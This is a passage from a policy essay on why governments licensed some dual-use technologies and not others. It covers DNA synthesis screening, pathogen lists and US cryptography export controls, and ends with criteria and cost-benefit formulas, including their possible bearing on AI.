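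That gap matters because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. Suppose four in five suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who tries one supplier at random would fail 80% of the time, but a buyer who tries five would have about a 67% chance of finding one that didn't catch it (1 − 0.8⁵). Refusing the sale therefore does much less good than refusing it and reporting the attempt. The new policy requires both suppliers and screening services to report suspicious orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that outsiders shouldn't be able to tell which suppliers are lax. Their targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

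Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole American market. The Senate version, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. PolicyRisk, in a piece of the same title, puts the maximum penalty at $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. Major American suppliers support such legislation, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

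Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for companies selling in the EU. The European Parliament and member governments then had to negotiate the text. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Hopkins also warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its regulators.

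### What the tests found

Outsiders have tested DNA suppliers much as government auditors tested the sellers of radioactive sources. In 2006 *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London home. In a larger test, reported in 2024 by Esvelt's group at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Many of them had said they were screening orders, which is a good reason for NIST to run its own tests instead of relying on suppliers' claims.

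AI design software can propose a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Screening programs can miss it because they compare sequences. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening programs on tens of thousands of such designs, and some programs missed many of them. The researchers told the developers privately and helped write updates, after which the programs caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful.

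*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a follow-up using shorter fragments. Two of the four updated programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and new versions improved the other two. The repairs were quick because a few programs do the screening for much of the industry. But the developers can't count on a friendly researcher to tell them about the next gap, and Horvitz calls for new methods that depend less on comparing sequences.

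### Names and functions

A list of organisms is easy to obey and enforce because a laboratory can check whether it has plague bacteria. Congress could attach prison terms to unlicensed possession because people can know in advance what the law forbids. But people base these lists on past experience. SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and American officials didn't add the virus to the select agent list until 2012, according to Azizi Search's *Select Agent Program*. That year's research policy covered 15 agents, none of them coronaviruses.

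A list also covers too much. Most of the genes in a dangerous bacterium do routine jobs such as repairing its cell wall, and many are nearly identical in harmless relatives. The danger comes from far fewer genes and from how they work together. A rule based on names can therefore delay an order for a harmless gene from a listed organism and let through an order for a harmful gene from an unlisted one.

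The obvious remedy is to regulate what a sequence or experiment does. In 2023, the US health department recommended that screening eventually move from regulated organisms to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity (HHS, 2023). The July 2026 research policy has already replaced its list with the seven outcomes. For DNA orders, NIST will maintain a list of worrying sequences and a method for identifying others.

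A DNA sequence's function is much harder to judge than its identity. Biologists often can't tell from a sequence alone what a new protein will do, and a detailed public catalog of dangerous functions would also help attackers, so part of the standard may have to stay secret from the people who must follow it. Experiments are even harder to judge, because the rule then depends on a forecast of the danger. Fouchier and his critics differed by a factor of millions in their estimates of the danger from the same ferret research.

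## Cryptography

Officials can check who is ordering synthetic DNA through the companies that make it, but they have no similar checkpoint for encryption software, because anyone with a copy can duplicate it almost for free and send it abroad in seconds. The United States nevertheless licensed its export for decades as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. American law never required a license to use encryption within the United States, but officials used export licenses to keep strong products away from foreigners whose messages the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, wanted to read. The same program that could hide a terrorist's plans or an army's orders also protected bank transfers and medical records.

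### Research outside the NSA

Until the 1970s, the NSA and its contractors did most of the advanced American work on codes, and nearly all of it was secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. In older systems the same key encrypted and decrypted a message, so two people had to exchange a secret key, perhaps by courier, before they could send encrypted messages. In a public-key system each person has a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

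A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version called RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can calculate the private key. Finding them is easy for small products but, as far as the public knows, impractical on ordinary computers for very large ones.

The NSA tried to slow this research in several ways, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress. An NSA employee warned an engineering society, unofficially, that a conference talk by Hellman's group might break export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, but later lifted it. When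 Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, applied for a grant from the National Science Foundation in 1980, the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, which would have let it check every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies should keep funding the field.

The two sides settled on a voluntary arrangement, unlike the "born secret" rule, which gave nuclear physicists no choice. From 1980, researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. By 1996 it had made only a few requests, and the Council found no lasting harm to academic research.

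### Forty bits

Before 1983, every export of cryptography needed an individual license from the State Department. Officials then gradually moved control of some products to the Commerce Department, whose rules were looser. By 1990 these included products that only verified a user's identity or detected tampering, since they didn't hide anything from the NSA. Products made solely for bank transactions could use encryption of any strength.

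In 1992, the government agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs could also move to Commerce if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values and each extra bit doubles the number. An attacker who simply tries every key at a rate of *r* keys per second will finish in

*T = 2ⁿ / r*

seconds, and on average will find the right key halfway through. The table compares two rates. An MIT student's computer reached the first in January 1996, and a machine built specially for the purpose reached the second in 1998.

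| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 830,000 keys a second | Full search at 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10²⁰ years |

Searching all 128-bit keys would take far longer than the universe has existed, about 10¹⁰ years, and no improvement in ordinary computers would make it feasible. The extra length adds almost no computing time for the user.

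The State Department checked compliance by sending the company test data and a key. The company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result, which had to match the known answer. This was an easy and reliable way to test whether a program used the approved method. But the National Research Council could find no technical basis for choosing 40 bits, and thought the figure was probably a political compromise.

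Encryption with 40-bit keys did not stay secure for long. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. The message was a made-up order sent to Netscape, the company behind the leading web browser. An MIT student also broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer.

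The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 for its own unclassified data, and banks used it widely. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, but the final version, on which the NSA had advised, had only 56 bits. Critics suspected the NSA of weakening it deliberately. The shorter key did make DES easier to break by trying every possible key, but some of the NSA's other suggestions appear to have strengthened it against a method of attack that few outsiders knew about.

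### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with public-key cryptography. Copies soon appeared on the internet and then abroad. In 1993, federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people around the world were using PGP.

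What counted as an export was unclear. The National Research Council could find no formal statement of whether a person exported a program by putting it on an American server, or whether a foreigner exported it by downloading it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department seemed to accept either of two precautions. One was to set the server to admit only computers in the United States and Canada. The other relied on foreigners to obey a notice that the software was for Americans and Canadians only. The owner would post the notice beside the program's current file name, which changed every few minutes.

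The Clinton administration meanwhile proposed strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In 1992, AT&T had announced an encrypted telephone that used DES, and officials feared that such phones would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, and two agencies would each hold half of it. During a call, the chip would transmit the temporary key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority to listen could collect the two halves, recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

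Almost everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan, but in February 1994 the government adopted it as a voluntary standard. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to keep investigators from getting the temporary key. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to verify the block of data that contained the key. A user's computer could therefore try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and send that block instead of the real one. Few private customers wanted the chip anyway. Foreign buyers in particular had little reason to choose a telephone whose keys the American government held.

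### What the controls delayed

The intelligence agencies expected encryption to spread despite export controls. Senior officials told the National Research Council that they would lose access to more and more foreign messages in the long run, and that the controls were a way to delay this. Licensing also let the NSA learn in detail how American products worked, because companies had to explain them to get permission to export.

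The Council's committee of 16, 13 of whom had security clearances, concluded that the delay was real. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies had built encryption into ordinary office software. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign program with built-in encryption. A foreigner could download a separate encryption program, but most people use whatever their software already includes.

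A lack of interest may explain much of what looked like successful control, since few Americans used encryption either, even though no law stopped them. The controls also did nothing to keep the major powers' messages readable, because those governments designed their own codes. The delay mainly affected businesses, smaller governments and private citizens.

Opponents of the controls pointed to products already on sale. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and an earlier count had found 450 from outside the United States. But the company had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures it had collected, and when the committee read some of the foreign brochures, it found serious flaws in the products. One British program accepted a one-character password. The committee added that American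 products were not necessarily better. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University partly addressed this problem by also examining the strength of the algorithms. It found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

Estimates of lost sales were much less certain. One trade group cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion in yearly revenue was at risk. A third forecast that by 2000 the rules could affect $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of computer systems. The committee couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The low estimates included only products bought for their encryption, while the high ones included every computer or program that might contain some. Losses were also hard to count because customers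 rarely explain why they chose another supplier, and some never asked American companies for a bid because they expected the license to take too long.

The harm that export controls did at home was easier to see. Netscape limited its free browser download to 40-bit encryption, because foreigners could download it too, and sold a stronger version in boxes. Most Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module that customers could replace, but many were unlikely to do so. The government had no legal power to directly restrict sales of encryption products inside the United States, but the FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" them.

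Officials and companies also disagreed about how well licensing worked. Officials said they approved nearly every application, usually within a few weeks. Companies replied that they didn't apply for products the NSA had informally told them it would reject. They also said that negotiations before a formal application could take far longer than the decision. One firm had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. The reasons for a refusal could be classified, and applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

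The National Research Council recommended relaxing export controls on encryption without abolishing them. It said that no law should restrict encryption within the United States and that products using 56-bit DES should be easy to export. It argued that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adapt. Tech Monitor reported that the council also opposed an immediate, aggressive push for key escrow but supported pilot projects.

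The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organizations could search all of its keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, built the machine in the table's last column for less than $250,000. In July 1998, the machine found a DES key in 56 hours.

### From munition to near-free export

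In November 1996, President Clinton moved export control of nearly all nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which took effect that December, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop or sell products with key recovery. Key recovery would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The bureau would review each company's progress every six months. After failing to persuade customers to buy Clipper, the government was now using export permission to get manufacturers to build a similar feature into their own products.

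Commerce Department rules normally required officials to consider whether a foreign buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. President Clinton's order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), set this requirement aside for encryption. He had determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. This position was reasonable while American software dominated the market, since a German bank might not bother to replace a popular American program with a more secure local one. It weakened as competent foreign products appeared.

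By 1999, a nonprofit had broken DES, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls, and a federal appeals court had ruled against the licensing rules. The European Union was also considering free trade in encryption among its members and some other countries. The sources don't establish which of these pressures mattered most.

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to nongovernment buyers almost anywhere after a technical review. Companies could start shipping 30 days after applying for the review unless the bureau objected. They could also sell retail encryption products to foreign governments. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code online without a review if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address.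 That October, a second rule with the same title removed the waiting period and the distinction between government and other buyers for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

Most of the remaining export controls work as a general license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, exporters can classify many products themselves and report them afterwards, while other products still require an application and a 30-day wait. The official who coordinates the reviews is at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. In 2021, the bureau dropped the advance review for many mass-market chips and software tools, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021). It also stopped requiring notice of open-source code that uses only published, standard cryptography. Open-source code that uses other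 methods still requires notice by email (Goodwin, 2021).

Exporters still need an individual license to export some sensitive items to certain buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *When a license is required* lists these items and buyers. "Favored countries" below means the countries on a list of mostly close American allies.

| Item | Who can't receive it without a license |
|---|---|
| High-capacity network equipment | "More sensitive" government buyers outside the favored countries |
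| Unpublished encryption source code, custom products, quantum cryptography and tools for breaking into networks | Any government buyer outside the favored countries |
| Products for breaking encryption | Government buyers, including those in favored countries |
| Technical know-how for nonstandard encryption | Any buyer outside the favored countries |

Exporting any of these to an embargoed country, such as Iran or North Korea, also requires a license. The government has largely given up controlling strong encryption itself and now concentrates on who buys specialized equipment and on tools for attacking other people's systems.

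### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

The 1992 agreement limited both the key that encrypted the message and the public key that programs usually used to exchange it. The public key could be at most 512 bits long. Public keys have to be longer than ordinary ones because an attacker can factor the number in the key instead of trying every possibility. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, after months of work.

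American websites supported these weak "export-grade" methods so that they could communicate with foreign browsers. After 2000 they no longer needed to, but many servers and browsers kept the old code. In March 2015, researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK that let an attacker take advantage of it. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker intercepted a browser's request for a secure connection and changed it to ask for export-grade encryption.
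2. The server replied with a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepted the weak key even though it had asked for a strong one.
4. The attacker factored the key, which by then took several hours and about $100 of rented computing, and could read or alter the traffic.

Many servers kept the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could factor it once and use the result against many visitors. When the researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of web servers with trusted certificates still supported export-grade RSA keys.

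Two months later, another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method of exchanging keys. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of calculations on that prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute.

Browser makers fixed both problems quickly. The people who maintained the software share the blame, since they'd had 15 years to remove the old code. Still, nobody weighing the controls in 1996 had considered that limiting the strength of foreigners' encryption would put Americans at risk long after the government lifted the limit.

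### Source code as speech

In 1994, officials ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs was free to export, but that a disk with the same programs needed a license. The Commerce Department kept this distinction when it took over in 1996, arguing that it was controlling what software could do on a computer, not the ideas it expressed. In 1997, PGP's supporters took advantage of the distinction by printing the program's source code (the form that people write and read) in books totaling more than 6,000 pages, shipping them to Europe and scanning them back into a computer.

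Two academics challenged the rules under the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, sued in February 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and discuss it at public meetings. Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code was speech for First Amendment purposes, and that December she found the State Department's licensing system unconstitutional. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in 1997.

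A panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government was therefore requiring a license before people could speak, which American courts seldom permit. The rules also lacked the usual protections, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no court review. The majority stressed that it was not ruling that all software is speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer, so it should not be protected just because experts also use it to communicate.

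In September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the case went back to the lower court, where it ended in 2003. The judge told Bernstein to return if the government ever made a concrete threat against him.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export his printed textbook chapter but would need a license for most of the programs. The district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered the code mainly functional. In April 2000, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that the government could regulate what the code does if it had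 a substantial interest and didn't restrict more speech than necessary. The case went back to the district court to apply that test to the new export rules, but no court ever decided whether they passed.

The two cases therefore established less than people often claim. The Sixth Circuit's ruling that source code is protected as speech still stands, but no appeals court ruling against encryption licenses remains in force, and the Supreme Court has never considered the question. Both cases concerned code that people had written for others to read, so they also leave open whether AI model weights, which nobody writes or reads line by line, are speech.

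### The flaws Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret

Cryptographers had their own reason to prefer openness. In a well-designed system, all the security lies in the user's key, so publishing the design lets other experts look for mistakes without helping an attacker. The National Research Council trusted DES partly because researchers had spent 20 years trying and failing to find a practical shortcut for breaking it. Publishing a successful attack, however, can help attackers until people replace the broken system.

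When an attack threatens nothing in use, researchers can publish it without that risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two such attacks, which Anthropic's researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Outsiders could check the first by running the code, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog. The second was harder to check, because even if a computer verifies a proof, an expert has to make sure it proves the right thing.

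On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the same algorithm won't remove them. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

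They said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The government had already urged a faster move to those standards on December 2. That day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat," but a statement from the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

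The case for secrecy is that replacing cryptography takes a long time, and even the name of the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. The two companies expect to finish replacing their own cryptography by mid-2027, and many organizations will be slower. But without the name, organizations can't tell which of their systems to replace first, and independent cryptographers can't check how serious the problem is. Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker who has already found the same flaws.

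How long secrecy helps depends on how soon somebody else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too, and both companies found weaknesses within months, which suggests that other capable teams could as well. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but those safeguards don't apply to other developers' models.

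The arrangement resembles the voluntary review of 1980, in which the NSA asked academics to show it papers they intended to publish, except that here the companies went to the government themselves. They cited no legal order to keep the methods secret and gave no date for publishing them.

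## The criteria that explain the five choices

The United States restricted both plutonium and strong encryption on grounds of national security. It still licenses plutonium, but it lifted most of its controls on encryption in 2000. Concern about national security therefore can't explain by itself which controls lasted. Seven questions about the technology explain more, and it helps to ask them in this order:

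1. Concentration of hazard: how much harm can one holder, item or use do at worst?
2. Bottleneck: does the dangerous activity depend on a scarce input or a small group of suppliers?
3. Verifiability: can an inspector tell compliance from violation at a tolerable cost?
4. Outside availability: can people get the same thing from suppliers the licensor doesn't control?
5. Separability: can rules restrict dangerous uses without restricting ordinary ones?
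6. Benefit of wide use: how much do people lose if they have to wait, pay more or go without?
7. Reversibility: can the authority withdraw access after giving it?

Hazard comes first because a license has little to prevent if the worst case is minor. The bottleneck, verifiability and outside availability affect how well a license can work. Separability and the benefit of wide use affect how much benefit a license would block. Reversibility affects whether an authority can safely wait for better evidence.

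| Criterion | Electricity | Nuclear materials | Recombinant DNA | Pathogens and synthetic DNA | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of hazard | Low: a building or a street | Very high: a city | Unknown in 1974, later low for laboratory strains | Very high: an epidemic | Indirect: hides what others plan |
| Bottleneck | Streets for suppliers, none for appliances | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Research grants | Stored samples and DNA suppliers | None after publication |
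| Verifiability | Good: inspectors can test wiring | Good, except for small losses at large plants | Limited: mostly self-reporting | Good for who has access, poor for missing traces | Good for products on sale, poor for online copies |
| Outside availability | Matters little, because harm is local | Low | Rose as companies and other countries took up the work | Moderate: nature, foreign laboratories and suppliers | High by the late 1990s |
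| Separability | High: appliances can stay free | High for reactors, low for enrichment plants | High once tests had cleared common hosts | High for listed agents, low for genes | Low: one program protects every kind of message |
| Benefit of wide use | Very large | Moderate | Large | Small for listed agents, large for synthetic DNA | Very large |
| Reversibility | High for fittings, low for networks | Fair for material, none for knowledge | Low if an organism spreads | Low if an organism spreads | None after publication |
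| Main result | Licensed suppliers, open appliances | Individual licenses with exemptions | Grant conditions, then broad exemptions | Individual licenses for listed agents, screening of DNA orders | Export licenses, then mostly a general license |

These entries are judgments made with knowledge of how each case turned out. Governments licensed electricity suppliers mainly because of monopoly and the use of public streets, which criteria based on harm can't explain. Those criteria do explain why people were free to buy lamps, since the worst a lamp could do was start a fire that an insurer could pay for.

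### Putting numbers on the choice

Let *L* be the harm a society expects under open diffusion, *e* the share of that harm a license would prevent, *D* the benefits lost because of the license and *A* the cost of administering it. Compared with open diffusion, the net value of the license is

*eL − D − A*.

The license is worthwhile only if *e* is greater than *(D + A) / L*. With invented values of *L* = 100, *D* = 20 and *A* = 5, in millions of dollars a year, the license must prevent more than 25% of the harm. If it prevents 80%, it is worth 80 − 20 − 5 = 55, but if it prevents only 10%, it is worth 10 − 20 − 5 = −15, a net loss to society.

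Good exemptions make a weak license easier to justify. If officials can exempt most ordinary users, reducing *D* from 20 to 5, the license needs to prevent only 10% of the harm to break even. A larger hazard also lowers the break-even point. With *L* = 1,000 and the original costs, preventing 2.5% of the harm is enough, so a leaky control on bomb material can still be worth having.

*L* is the formula's weak point because it depends on how likely a disaster is. If *L* is really 10 and not 1,000, even a perfect license loses money. Fouchier and his critics disagreed about the danger of the ferret experiments by far more than that factor of 100. The formula also assumes that a license can only reduce harm, but the encryption controls created some. Vermeer notes that researchers found flaws as late as 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that public safety organizations use, and linked them to export-grade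 cryptography.

Reversibility doesn't appear in the formula because it concerns timing. Suppose a new technology has a one-in-four chance of causing harm of 100 a year and is otherwise harmless, and a year of research will show which is true. Expected harm in the first year is 25, so a license that prevents 80% of it appears to be worth 20 − 25 = −5.

But if the research finds danger, an effective license is worth +55 in the second year, and a one-in-four chance of that is worth 13.75. If nobody can recall the technology once it has spread, the society must license it from the first year to keep that chance. Licensing in the first year is worth −5, so the two years together are worth 13.75 − 5 = +8.75. If the authority can withdraw access, it should allow the technology for a year and license it only if it proves dangerous, which is worth the full 13.75.

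The best argument for the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research is that no one could have recalled a harmful organism. This argument assumes that people keep learning about a technology while restrictions are in force. Early nuclear law hindered that learning, because its limits on technical data slowed the companies trying to find out whether power reactors were practical.

### What officials thought at the time

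Nobody made these calculations in 1882 or 1946, so some of the criteria may fit only because they come from people looking back.

The importance of bomb material was clear at the time. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government its owner, and officials soon realized how much inspection the material would need. In a 1955 memo quoted in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), the State Department expected inspectors to need "complete access to plants and full operational knowledge." Another official wrote in 1967 that American intelligence could often find a nuclear plant but usually couldn't tell what went on inside it.

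Officials were less clear about the limits of secrecy. President Truman wanted Americans to be "trustees of this new force," Vermeer recalls, and the 1946 Act covered technical information as well as material. Experience showed only later that control of the material would last much longer than control of the knowledge.

People raised most of the relevant criteria in the encryption debate while the controls were still in force. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the benefits of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Officials knew that foreigners could get encryption elsewhere, but President Clinton's order let them disregard that fact. Officials didn't foresee that the weak versions approved for export would endanger Americans years later.

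The biologists of 1974 openly based their pause on uncertainty. The later exemptions were based on evidence that the usual laboratory bacteria were harmless. Congress tightened the law on pathogens after a mail-order scare and then the anthrax letters. The small number of laboratories made registration practical but didn't prompt Congress to act.

Of the five explanations, the one for electricity relies most on hindsight. It uses Shavell's theory of liability to explain why insurers set good standards, but that theory appeared about 90 years after insurers started Underwriters Laboratories.

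### Two pairs of cases

The government tried to control knowledge as well as products for both nuclear materials and cryptography, and in both cases the knowledge became public. But people who read how a hydrogen bomb works still had no plutonium, while anyone who downloaded PGP could use it on an ordinary computer.

Nuclear materials and encryption differ in more than their need for a scarce physical input. A nuclear bomb can destroy a city, while encryption does harm only by hiding what somebody else is doing. Encryption was also much more useful to ordinary businesses. Either of these differences could explain why the government kept strict controls on plutonium and relaxed those on software.

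A comparison within nuclear technology is better evidence that a physical bottleneck matters, because fewer other things vary. Bomb designs and bomb material involve the same hazard, government and enemies. A. Q. Khan could copy centrifuge designs and pass them on, but the countries that received them still had to build the machines and enrich the uranium.

Research on recombinant DNA and on dangerous pathogens uses the same science and often happens in the same laboratory. But only the pathogens included a short list of agents that people already knew to be deadly, so Congress could make it a crime to hold them without registering. A law on recombinant DNA would have had to cover a technique that biologists can apply to almost any organism. NIH made the same distinction in its own rules, since its exemption for common laboratory bacteria doesn't cover DNA from the more dangerous pathogens.

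The fears in the two cases also differed. In the 1970s people worried that a well-meaning scientist would have an accident, and by 2002 they worried about murderers. Scientists who fear an accident have a reason to follow voluntary guidelines that murderers lack. The supporters of the 1977 bills also had no victims to point to. The existence of a list explains why registration could work, but the anthrax letters better explain why Congress required it in 2002.

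### Vermeer's four characteristics

Vermeer compared four technologies with a shorter set of criteria.

| Technology | Does it threaten security or safety? | Is it dual-use? | Is it hard for newcomers to develop? | Does it depend on physical things that someone can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
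| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The internet is a useful check on the seven criteria because they don't come from its history. Governments could have controlled its cables and servers, but its first developers saw no obvious threat to safety or national security, and the United States deliberately left its technical standards to private organizations. A bottleneck makes a license possible, but governments have little reason to require one if they don't see a serious hazard.

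The most disputable entry in Vermeer's table is the "no" for whether genetic engineering was dual-use, meaning that it had both civilian and military applications. Vermeer explains in a footnote that the table describes policies at the time of the Asilomar conference, and the report treats biological weapons separately, partly because an international norm forbids them. But a technology can still be used to make a banned weapon. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined its consensus. Their government had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and was secretly starting a program to develop new ones with genetic engineering.

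If the entry were "yes," all four technologies would be dual-use, and a feature they all share can't explain why governments treated them differently.

Agreement between a government and the people developing a technology also has more weight in Vermeer's account than in the seven criteria. Cryptographers accepted voluntary review of their papers around 1980, and it caused little trouble, but software companies never accepted the export limits of the 1990s and looked for ways around them. Such agreement raises *e* in the formula, because people who accept a rule need less policing.

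Vermeer describes three possibilities for AI. If dangerous AI requires large resources and physical assets that someone can monitor, parts of the nuclear system may be useful. If AI poses little risk, private standards like those of the internet may be enough. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer sees more promise in norms like those biologists developed and warns against repeating the fight over encryption.

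### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe observe that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. They ask two more precise questions to explain why countries have agreed to limit some weapons and not others.

One criterion is how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy. Deep integration makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others.

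| | Military uses are easy to distinguish | Military uses are hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreement needs intrusive inspections, but countries can accept them, as with nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Countries mostly check from a distance or limit inspections, as with warships | A "dead zone" with little chance of a verifiable agreement, as with cyber weapons |

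They classified 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They graded 23 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. Some of that support is weaker than it looks. Motor vehicles, for example, count as strong support because no arms control treaty limits them, but there is little reason to think that any government wanted such a treaty.

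Technologies that changed over time provide more persuasive evidence. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, the United States wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still took off from open pads. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspections.

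By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites. Relations between the superpowers also changed during these years, but poor relations alone don't explain why they agreed on missiles in 1979 but not on satellites.

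Biotechnology since 1953 is in the dead zone, which contradicts Vermeer's "no." Nuclear technology is outside it because it has few uses, even though the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An inspector at a nuclear plant therefore learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

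Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Their data support this less directly than it may appear, because AI resembles technologies they excluded. They left out electricity because it improves weapons without being one, and cryptology because it plays a supporting role. They describe AI in similar terms, as a technology that enables many others.

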